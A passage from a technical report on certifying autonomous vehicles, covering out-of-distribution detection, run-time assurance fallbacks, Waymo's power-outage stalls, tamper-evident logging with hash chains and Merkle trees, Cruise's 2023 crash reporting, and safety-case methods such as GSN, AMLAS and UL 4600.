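Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and flags 5% of familiar ones, which is better than most of the results above. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 10 million frames, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 499,995 of the 9,999,900 familiar frames, or about 5,300 false alarms for each true one. At ten frames a second, the car would have a false alarm every two seconds, so it could not stop for each one.

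Pooling frames over time seems to solve this. The monitor could raise an alarm only when it flags at least eight of the ten frames in a second. If errors in different frames are independent, it would still catch 98.8% of the seconds with unfamiliar conditions and would raise a false alarm about once in 20 years of driving.

But errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, because frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Suppose that for 1% of the time the car passes something harmless, such as a mural of a street, that triggers the detector in every frame. Pooling removes the scattered false alarms but still leaves 36 of these per hour. Unfamiliar frames also come in runs. If the 100 unfamiliar frames in the example are one ten-second event in 278 hours of driving, the car has about 10,000 false alarms at that rate for one real event.

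Pooling results across frames can't recover an object that the detector misses in every frame, and it takes time. At 40 mph, a car travels 18 metres in one second, so pooling for one second would lengthen its stop on a wet road from 49 metres to 67. A developer can still use a detector with many false alarms if each alarm triggers only a mild response, such as slowing slightly or giving more weight to the radar.

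### What a detector can learn from familiar data

A detector trained only on familiar data has no examples of the unfamiliar inputs it must detect. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that, in several settings, no algorithm can approach the best available detector for every kind of unfamiliar input, however much familiar data it trains on.

Training data do not always show which images a detector should flag as unfamiliar. Suppose 1% of the training images are blurred. In one city, all the unfamiliar images are blurred too, and there are enough of them that the best detector flags blurred images. In another city, all the unfamiliar images are sharp, so the best detector accepts blurred images. The training data are the same for both cities, so no algorithm can work out from them which detector to produce. This problem arises because familiar and unfamiliar images can look alike. *On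 the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility results but adds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable in such cases.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because it required one amount of data to be enough in every case. If the amount may depend on the case, several of the negative results become positive. This is encouraging for researchers but less useful to an authority, because an applicant who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will occur may not know when they have enough data.

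### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance scores don't measure whether an image comes from a different source. MSP and energy measure how sure the classifier is about which familiar label to choose, while the Mahalanobis distance measures whether the image's features are unusual. Training also doesn't push a classifier to learn features that its own task doesn't need.

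One experiment used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as unfamiliar to a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart. The AUROC was 0.537, because the network's training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs. Uncertainty scores can also wrongly flag familiar images. Classifiers are unsure about familiar photographs that contain several objects, and uncertainty scores separated these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

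They also examined the usual remedies. Adding an "anything else" class worked for unfamiliar objects that resembled that class's training examples. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters or mice. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers lowered its accuracy on distorted familiar images by more than 10%. Larger networks did better, but even with the largest, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the two.

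One reply is that modern networks often have the necessary features but lack the right labels. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave a network trained on images and text the names of the unfamiliar classes, the share it missed on their hard set fell to 6%. The share was still about 51% when a language model guessed the names. An applicant can therefore improve detection by listing more unfamiliar things, but a person or a model still has to come up with them.

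Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and energy scores seem useful even when they flag familiar scenes, because an authority cares more about errors than about novelty. If a crowded but familiar scene makes the network unsure, slowing down is sensible even though the scene is not out-of-distribution (OOD). But this defence doesn't cover images that the network gets wrong with high confidence, which an authority should worry about most.

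Testing a detector is circular in a similar way, because the tester has to supply the unfamiliar cases. A detector scores too well on datasets that developers used to fit it. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, this raised one detector's AUROC from 0.747 to 0.945. Tuning a single number on a separate validation dataset caused no such inflation, so an authority can allow some tuning, but it should require tests on kinds of unfamiliar input that developers did not use to build the detector. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of input that someone thought to collect.

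### Letting a simple controller take over

No monitor can catch every mistake the network makes, so engineers can instead limit the harm those mistakes cause. In run-time assurance, a complex controller, such as a neural network, drives the car only while a simple controller could still prevent an accident. A switch checks this many times a second and gives control to the simple controller before that stops being true. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early form, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Run-time assurance makes certification much easier because engineers have to verify the switch and the simple controller but not the network.

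For example, the robotaxi needs 49 metres to stop from 40 mph on a wet road. If the switch checks the distance ten times a second, the car travels 1.8 metres between checks. The switch must therefore trigger braking once a stationary obstacle is within about 51 metres. Until then, the car can still stop in time whatever the network does at that speed.

The guarantee holds only if the switch receives correct information. If the distance comes from a camera network that misclassifies a flood as asphalt, the switch will never act, so the distance should come from a different kind of sensor. Like simulation results, the guarantee also depends on the assumed braking rate. On a road more slippery than assumed, the car may hit the obstacle even if the switch and the controller work exactly as the engineers verified.

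The right fallback depends on the system. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but a landing aid can remove its guidance from the display if the pilot has time to land without it. A robotaxi can stop in its lane, which is quick but blocks traffic. It can also pull over, which takes longer and requires finding a safe space, or ask a remote worker for help, which requires a connection and someone free to answer.

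Carmakers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state that a car should fall back to. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the definition to set a minimum standard. Smith says that a car that just pauses in an active lane, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4.

### When a whole fleet falls back at once

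On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

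The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages during the outage, based on Waymo's own data, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* adds that each lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it is probably counting stoppages, since Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the Bay Area fleet at just over 800 cars.

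SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports a 53-minute wait in one case.

Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car, but an example with invented figures shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute for a fleet of 800 cars. Normally each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes about 7 requests a minute. In a power cut, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving, so 800 moving cars would make 80 requests a minute. The number of cars stopped and waiting for an answer then grows until only about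 200 are still moving, since those 200 make as many requests as the staff can answer. The other 600 stand in the road for an average of half an hour each.

An assessor who tested one car at one dark junction would probably have seen it ask for help, wait a few seconds and cross safely. The assessor would have missed that a power cut affects every car at once and that they all depend on the same staff. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so freeing one car may require moving another first.

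Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about outages so that they cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also weakens a safety check, so an authority should ask for evidence that the cars cross safely without it. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman calls for proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants regulators to require backup remote operations. A useful test would trigger the fallback in every car in a district at once, with slow or lost communications, and measure how many cars block the road and for how long. An earthquake could cut the power and the mobile network together, so at least one fallback should work without remote help.

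### Emergency scenes and the fallback of stopping

Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews outside the power cut. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to their developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo, which then had driverless operations in 11 American cities, as the letter's main target. NHTSA said it would meet the developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

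In the letter, NHTSA calls the problem a "functional insufficiency" and rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". ISO 21448 uses the same term for a weakness in a system's specification or performance. If NHTSA is right, the main remedy is to include emergency scenes in the ODD, with a stated response to each, and have the applicant test them like any other listed condition, rather than to improve the OOD detector.

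Stopping is not always a safe fallback. A car that stops because it cannot interpret flashing lights may block the fire engine. The applicant therefore has to show that the fallback avoids a collision and leaves a clear path for emergency vehicles. The opinion article in Streetsblog proposes that regulators also define what a remote worker may authorise and require a reliable way for authorised people at the scene to intervene. Firefighters would need a way to move the car without calling the company, because its hotline was also overloaded on 20 December.

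## Keeping records an auditor can check

Outsiders can count the stoppages during San Francisco's power cut only because Waymo supplied the data. The city had its own log of calls to Waymo's hotline, so it didn't have to rely on the company for a record of those calls. An auditor checking a claim about a rare condition needs a detailed record from the applicant and a way to tell whether it is complete and unaltered. The auditor may be the authority's assessor, a crash investigator or an independent researcher.

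### What to record

| Record | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Origin of each batch of training and test data | Whether the test data came from the same cars, places or patients as the training data |
| Versions of the model weights and software | Whether the system in use is the one that passed the tests |
| Version of the operational design domain (ODD) | Which conditions the certificate covered on the day of an event |
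| Every test run, including failures and discarded runs | Whether the applicant reported only a selection |
| Monitor alarms | How many alarms were false, and whether one came before a failure |
| ODD exits | Whether the system responded as the applicant promised |
| Human interventions | How much the system depended on people |
| Later changes to the system, the ODD or the records | Which of the older evidence still applies |

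For a language model, the developer might also keep the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

Discarded test runs are easy to leave out of the records, and some discards are legitimate, such as when a simulator crashes. Suppose a system's failure rate is exactly at the limit, so it has a 5% chance of completing the required test without a failure. A developer who runs the test ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean run. If the auditor sees only that run, the rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate that the full set of runs doesn't support. The applicant should therefore number every run before it starts and give a reason for each discard.

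### From one ODD exit back to the claim

Suppose the applicant has given the sample robotaxi its heavy-rain speed rule and claims that the car slows to 30 mph or less within five seconds whenever rain exceeds 8 mm per hour. An invented record of one such exit might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213,907 |
| Time and place | 14 February, 21:14:07, Mission Street |
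| System | Car 117, software 6.2, hash (digital fingerprint) of the model weights |
| ODD version | 14 |
| Condition | Rain at 8.6 mm per hour, limit 8, from the windscreen sensor |
| Alarms | ODD monitor only |
| Response | Slowed from 38 to 30 mph in 4.1 seconds |
| Human intervention | None |
| Outcome | No contact; rain back under the limit at 21:31 |
| Raw data | One minute before to one minute after |
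| Later changes | 3 March: sensor recalibrated, reading corrected to 9.1; original kept |

An auditor can trace this entry to the claim in five steps.

1. Look up version 14 of the ODD and confirm that the limit of 8 mm per hour applied on that date.
2. Compare the software and weights with the approved versions, and find the test runs of the speed rule on those versions. If the applicant tested the rule only on software 6.1, the tests concern a different system.
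3. Recalculate the 4.1 seconds from the raw speed data.
4. Count all the exits, since the claim covers every one. If the log has 412 exits for rain and the car slowed in time in 409 of them, the claim is false as stated.
5. Compare the log with weather radar. If the radar shows 430 occasions when a car drove in rain above the limit, 18 have no entry. The car's sensor may have read too low, or the radar may be wrong about a single street.

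The last step needs data from outside the company, and it is the only one that can reveal an exit the car didn't notice.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk and monitor the system after sale. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must keep the technical documentation for ten years, including the description of where the data came from and the dated and signed test reports.

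Six months is short for rare conditions. If a fleet meets a condition once a year on average, there is a 61% chance (e^−0.5) that six months of logs contain no example of it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their existing approval laws, but future rules under those laws must take its logging requirement into account.

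ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems, to supply some of the missing detail. It sets out what a logging function should be able to do and gives a common structure for log entries. An applicant still has to use its own ODD and hazard analysis to work out which events matter for its product.

Cars have long had event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that these recorders typically save data only if a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so they may miss collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. One common trigger is a change in speed of 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, but a two-tonne car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h loses only about 1.5 km/h.

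UN Regulation No. 160 on event data recorders excludes the vehicle's identity, its location, and the date and time from the recorded data. This protects drivers' privacy, but nobody can tell from the data alone whether a car was inside its operational design domain (ODD).

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that each vehicle must carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends logging events such as ODD exits and fallbacks with a time stamp, and recording detailed data only around triggers such as collisions. According to UNECE, the expert group on recorders agreed to require images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that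 the draft required protection against manipulation, standard data formats and the manufacturer's help in interpreting the data. It also notes that the global rules don't automatically change American law.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its rule, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, in April 2026. Under it, a manufacturer must certify that each car stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision in autonomous mode. The data must be readable with a commercially available tool, and the manufacturer must keep them for three years.

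### What a triggered recorder loses

These vehicle recorders all need a trigger to save detailed data. Suppose the sample robotaxi's camera network mistakes water from a burst main for wet asphalt, and the car drives through it. The water is 12 cm deep, 2 cm over the car's limit, but the car gets through and no monitor raises an alarm. The recorder soon overwrites the images. A DSSAD would not log an ODD exit either, because the car never detected one. The next car may encounter 40 cm of water in the same place, and the engineers will have no record of the earlier mistake that could have warned them.

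A wider trigger would catch some near misses. According to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, the European Commission proposed one in late 2025, based on time to collision, and associations of carmakers and suppliers submitted a position paper on it. Time to collision is the gap to another object divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a car 10 metres behind a van and closing at 5 metres per second has two seconds. But a car can't calculate the time to a collision with a pedestrian it hasn't detected. The UN experts left near misses to a second phase of their work, and according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, they still had to clarify the concept and how it would contribute to safety.

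Manufacturers also object that sensitive triggers fill the memory. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) argues that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for data that a lorry must store for several months. It prefers triggers such as a detected collision. That is reasonable for reconstructing crashes, but hard stops that did not end in a crash would be particularly useful to someone looking for unfamiliar conditions. An operator could upload the records of those stops each night instead of keeping them in the vehicle.

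California now requires a company that applies to deploy driverless cars to report braking events and immobilised vehicles from the previous 12 months. It no longer requires a report every time a test driver takes over. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that those reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. A takeover now counts only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. This makes the figures easier to interpret, but they may omit cases in which a driver took over because the scene looked strange, although the system had not malfunctioned.

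### Continuous, triggered and random recording

An operator could instead record everything, or record at random moments. The comparison below assumes 800 cars that each drive 12 hours a day and produce 100 megabytes of compressed sensor data per second. Triggered recording keeps one minute per car per day, and random recording keeps one-minute clips that total 0.1% of driving time.

| | Continuous | Triggered | Random |
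|---|---|---|---|
| Storage per day | 3,456 terabytes | 4.8 terabytes | 3.5 terabytes |
| What it can estimate | How often any condition or event visible in the data occurs | How often the trigger fires, and what happened each time | Time spent in each condition, and the rate of fairly common events, noticed or not |
| Main gap | Someone has to find the events in 9,600 hours of data a day | Events that don't set off the trigger | Very rare events |
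| Whom it records | Everyone the cars pass | People near an incident | A small random share of passers-by |

Random clips are good for measuring exposure, such as wet-road mileage, which Waymo's published record omits. The sample fleet would save 576 random clips a day, or about 17,000 a month. If 5% of driving time were on wet roads, a month of clips would estimate that share to within about 0.3 percentage points, assuming the clips were independent. Clips from the same storm are not independent, so the real error would be larger.

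The random clips are a poor way to find rare events. If the cars have an unnoticed near miss once per 1,000 hours, the fleet has about ten a day, but the clips include one only about every hundred days.

An operator can improve on this by recording a larger share of the time spent in unusual conditions. Suppose a car records 10% of its driving in heavy rain and 0.1% of the rest. Each clip is then weighted by 1 divided by its chance of selection, so a clip from heavy rain counts as 10 and any other clip counts as 1,000. Importance sampling uses the same correction, which works only if every moment has some chance of selection and the operator cannot influence the draw.

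The most useful arrangement is probably a small continuous log combined with triggered and random clips. A log of speed, position, detected objects and monitor scores might take 10 kilobytes per second, or 0.35 terabytes a day for the fleet. With the clips, the total is under 9 terabytes a day, about 0.25% of the full stream. Even the small log is a privacy risk, because its positions and times can show where a passenger lives. The operator should store it separately from passengers' names and limit who can read it.

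Regulators face the same trade-off over how much detail to record. For a further stage of the rules on ordinary event recorders, the UN experts chose ten readings per second over two, despite the industry's concern about the burden. A vehicle at 40 mph travels 9 metres between readings at two per second, and 1.8 metres at ten per second.

### How a log can reveal later changes

An applicant might alter an entry after an accident. A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect this with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with that hash.

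In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash. Write eᵢ for entry i, H for the hash function, and ‖ for joining two pieces of data:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Suppose the log has three entries: an alarm, the car slowing down, and the rain ending. The company calculates h₁ from an agreed starting value and the alarm, h₂ from h₁ and the slowing, and h₃ from h₂ and the end of the rain. If it later deletes the alarm, h₁ changes, and so do h₂ and h₃. An auditor who already holds h₃ will find that the altered log no longer produces it.

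The company could still recalculate the whole chain if it kept the only copy of h₃. It therefore has to give the latest hash to someone outside the company at regular intervals. If it does so once a day, it can still rewrite up to a day's entries unnoticed.

Checking a chain is slow because the auditor may have to process every entry. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one entry without processing all the others. For four entries a, b, c and d, the company builds the tree in three steps.

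1. Hash each entry: A = H(a), B = H(b), C = H(c), D = H(d).
2. Hash the results in pairs: AB = H(A ‖ B), CD = H(C ‖ D).
3. Hash those together to get the root: R = H(AB ‖ CD).

The company gives R to the authority. To prove later that c was in the log, the company supplies c and two hashes, D and AB. The auditor calculates C from c, then CD from C and D, then the root from AB and CD, and compares the result with R. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries.

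Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A million entries need 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, so the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose false website certificates.

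An auditor can use these proofs to test whether a company still has all its records. The auditor picks 300 entry numbers at random and asks for each entry with its proof. If the company has lost or withheld 1% of the entries, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The tree also lets the company delete entries for privacy reasons. The company can delete c and keep C, and every other proof will still work. It should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could work out a short entry, such as a number plate, by hashing all the possibilities.

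### What an intact log leaves unproved

A valid proof shows that an entry has not changed since the company handed over the root, but not that the entry was true or that the company logged everything.

A car can write a numbered entry every second, even when nothing happens, so that a gap in the numbers shows that the recorder stopped or that someone removed entries. The numbering does not reveal events that the car failed to recognise, such as the unnoticed flood. To find those events, an auditor needs random clips or outside sources like weather data, emergency calls and towing invoices.

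A sensor can sign its data with a secret key, which shows that the reading came from that sensor but not that it is correct. A rain sensor covered in mud will still sign a reading of zero in a storm. A second sensor of a different kind protects against false readings better than a signature does.

Outside timestamps limit when someone could have written an entry. A timestamping service receives the entry's hash, adds the time and signs both, which proves that the entry existed by then. In 1995, the company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the *New York Times*, so that anyone could check it against old newspapers. To prove that an entry is not older than claimed, the record keeper can include a number that nobody could have predicted, such as the latest output of a public random-number service.

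To prevent selective reporting, the applicant can preregister a test by giving the authority the software version, the number of runs, the pass mark and the rules for discarding runs before the test starts. The auditor then expects every planned run to have a result or a valid reason for not having one. However, the applicant could try versions privately and register the test only after finding one that passes. The authority can prevent this by choosing the test cases after the applicant has handed over the hash of the final weights.

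Attested hardware can show that a particular model produced a particular result. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer and a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change.

1. The chip hashes the test program as it loads.
2. The program hashes the model weights and the test set, then runs the test.
3. The chip signs a statement that contains the three hashes and the score.
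4. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the hash of the weights with that of the system in service.

The applicant doesn't have to show the authority its weights, and the authority can encrypt the test images so that the applicant never sees them. But the signed score is only as informative as the test set, and an applicant can still withhold a poor result from an attested run unless it registered the run beforehand.

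The hardware is not completely secure either. In the *TEE.fail* attack of 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from machines with current Intel and AMD server chips. The attack required physical access to the machine, and applicants have that access to their own computers. An authority that relies on attestation should therefore run the test on a machine the applicant does not control.

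### Cruise's incomplete account of a crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misread the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met officials from the DMV and NHTSA the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the pullover or the dragging before those meetings. Staff intended to rely on the full video to show what happened, but internet problems interrupted it in some meetings, and they did not describe the dragging aloud. The DMV later maintained that it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise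 also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors submitting a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine.

The car had recorded the dragging, but the officials needed their own copy of the whole record, with its first and last entry numbers, and time to watch it without the company. A tamper-evident log would then have let them confirm that no entries between those two were missing. Neither a better recorder nor a hash chain would have solved this problem by itself.

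The required recording period also matters. California's recorder rule specifies the 30 seconds before a collision, but in this case the car's worst mistake came afterwards. The UN rule, which requires data for 7 seconds after the trigger, would cover some movements of this kind. It would be safer to require data until the car has finally come to rest and a person has checked that nobody is underneath it.

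### Whether the car was inside its ODD

An authority can make incident reporting a condition of approval, but NHTSA gets its crash reports through a standing order to named companies. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), companies must report a driverless car's crash within five days if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a strike on someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Reports of some less serious crashes are due the following month.

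In May 2026, AAMVA, an association of American and Canadian motor vehicle agencies, asked NHTSA to also have companies state whether the car was inside its ODD when it crashed (*Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators*, 2026). AAMVA argues that the answer would help show whether the crash came from a design defect, a decision to deploy the car there or an operator's failure.

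The form seems to have this field already. NHTSA names it, the software version and the narrative as the three fields for which several companies have claimed confidentiality. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) confirms that companies can still make these claims under the current order, from June 2025. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* explains that when a company claims confidentiality, a standard notice replaces the answer in the public data. Only NHTSA can then read the original, though outside researchers would need these three fields to connect a crash with a certificate, because they identify the system, the conditions and what happened.

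Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets. A yes-or-no answer about the ODD hardly seems like one, especially since California already requires companies to send their ODD to the local authorities where the cars will operate.

A bare "yes" is hard to check, so publishing only the answer would not be enough. On the day Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation, or operational design domain (ODD), after the San Antonio flood, a car on the same road in the same weather would probably have been inside the ODD in the morning and outside it after the change. The form should therefore include the ODD version, the condition closest to its limit, the measured value and the limit, as in "version 14, rain 8.6 mm per hour, limit 8".

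Researchers would also need to know how far the cars drove outside their ODD without crashing. Suppose 3 of a company's 60 crashes happened outside it. If 5% of the miles were also driven outside it, the crash rate was the same inside and outside. If only 0.1% were, the crash rate was about 50 times as high outside.

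## Building the safety case and judging it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a robotaxi, it has to explain why all the evidence together shows that the car is safe enough, because a coverage figure or a crash rate alone doesn't justify approval. UNECE's new rules for automated driving rely heavily on a safety case. Conventional standards mostly list the evidence to produce, and the NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* identifies the explicit argument as the main novelty of safety cases.

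### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the car stops before deep water". Evidence is a record, such as a set of test results. The argument is the reason why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one.

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Each claim, or "goal", goes in a rectangle. Below it, a parallelogram holds the strategy for splitting the claim into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence. Ovals at the side hold assumptions and justifications, and a diamond marks a claim whose support is unfinished. An assessor can spot a missing piece without reading hundreds of pages, but still has to read the evidence to judge its quality.

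*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) separates arguments about the product from arguments about the development process and about compliance with standards. The separation is useful because a company can follow every procedure and still build a car that drives into a flood.

### A case for heavy rain

Suppose the robotaxi's operator wants approval to drive in rain of 8 to 10 mm per hour. The camera network is outside its operational design domain (ODD) in such rain, so the car relies on radar to find standing water. The top claim is that in these conditions the car enters water deeper than 10 cm on at most one trip in 100,000. By the rule of three, supporting this claim with test driving alone would take 300,000 heavy-rain trips without a failure. The operator has 20,000, so most of the support must come from other sources.

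The applicant splits the top claim in two, one part for conditions that engineers have listed and one for conditions they haven't. All the details are invented, and a full case would also cover pedestrians and other traffic.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | The car slows to 30 mph or less within five seconds when rain exceeds 8 mm per hour | Log of ODD exits |
| Listed | The radar finds deep water from at least 30 metres away | Track tests in artificial rain |
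| Listed | From 30 mph, the car stops within 30 metres on a wet road | Two simulation campaigns |
| Listed | Above 10 mm per hour, the car parks clear of traffic | A drill with every car in one district |
| Unlisted | Engineers have searched for missing conditions and added those they found | Hazard analysis, and a count of the kinds of surprise seen only once |
| Unlisted | The car stops for deep water whatever its source | Tests that the assessor designed and kept secret |
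| Unlisted | After one car enters deep water, the operator closes the area to the others within ten minutes | Unannounced, timed drills |

A safety case applies to a specific environment, so Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what handles departures from that environment. An applicant has to answer this question in the branch of the safety case that covers unlisted conditions. Nobody can test a condition that nobody has thought of, so the claims in this branch concern the search for such conditions and the response when one occurs.

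The applicant also writes out the assumptions and what follows if they are wrong.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| A wet road allows braking at 4 m/s² | At 3.5 m/s², the car needs 32 metres to stop from 30 mph instead of 29, and reaches the water |
| The rain sensor reads correctly | The car may keep its normal speed, and the log may show no exit |
| Streets in service flood like the streets in the tests | The test results do not carry over |

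### The York method for the learned part

If a neural network interprets the radar signal, the claim about finding water needs its own argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for building one. For the water detector, the stages might be as follows:

1. Scoping: engineers take a safety requirement for the whole car and assign part of it to the network, such as reporting deep water from 30 metres away.
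2. Safety requirements: they translate this into things they can measure on the network. These must include performance, such as the share of flooded stretches it misses, and robustness, such as how it copes with spray.
3. Data management: they specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Model learning: they train candidate networks, test them on the internal set, choose one and record the reasons.
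5. Verification: they test the chosen network on data that the developers have never seen. The people who collect these data look for realistic ways to make it fail.
6. Deployment: they install the network in the car and test it together with the other components.

In AMLAS, engineers can return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern for the applicant to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

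AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the requirements assigned to that component are correct. An applicant could therefore complete all six stages perfectly for the wrong requirement. The method also leaves room for judgement about which gaps in coverage are acceptable. In one of its examples, a sign reader faces 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, or 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot cover everything and ask the applicant to explain why the gaps do not matter. An assessor should read those explanations especially carefully.

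AMLAS mainly addresses networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment. For newer cars that also take instructions from passengers, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) adds GSN patterns for rejecting dangerous instructions and carrying out safe ones.

### What UL 4600 makes the applicant consider

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of whole autonomous products, such as driverless cars. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists the topics an applicant must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity, interaction with people and the product's whole life cycle. The standard sets no pass mark, acceptable level of risk or minimum number of test miles. The applicant must still argue that the mix of analysis, simulation and driving is adequate, both for the first vehicle and for every software update (UL, 2023).

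Most of the standard consists of prompts, which range from mandatory to recommended. They include lightning striking a moving car and the detection of black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. An applicant may skip prompts that don't apply to the product. The prompts help with conditions that other engineers have already thought of. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" and says design teams are expected to add their own items to cover other conditions. The third edition, from March 2023, added requirements on what a vehicle does after an incident, seven months before the Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a crash.

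UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may be an employee of the applicant. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that the developer need not show the safety case to anyone outside the company. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly checked that the case was complete and traceable. Under the second, the assessor also checks the case's technical substance. An authority that relies on the standard should still ask for the whole case and an assessor of its own choosing.

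### How an assessor tests the argument

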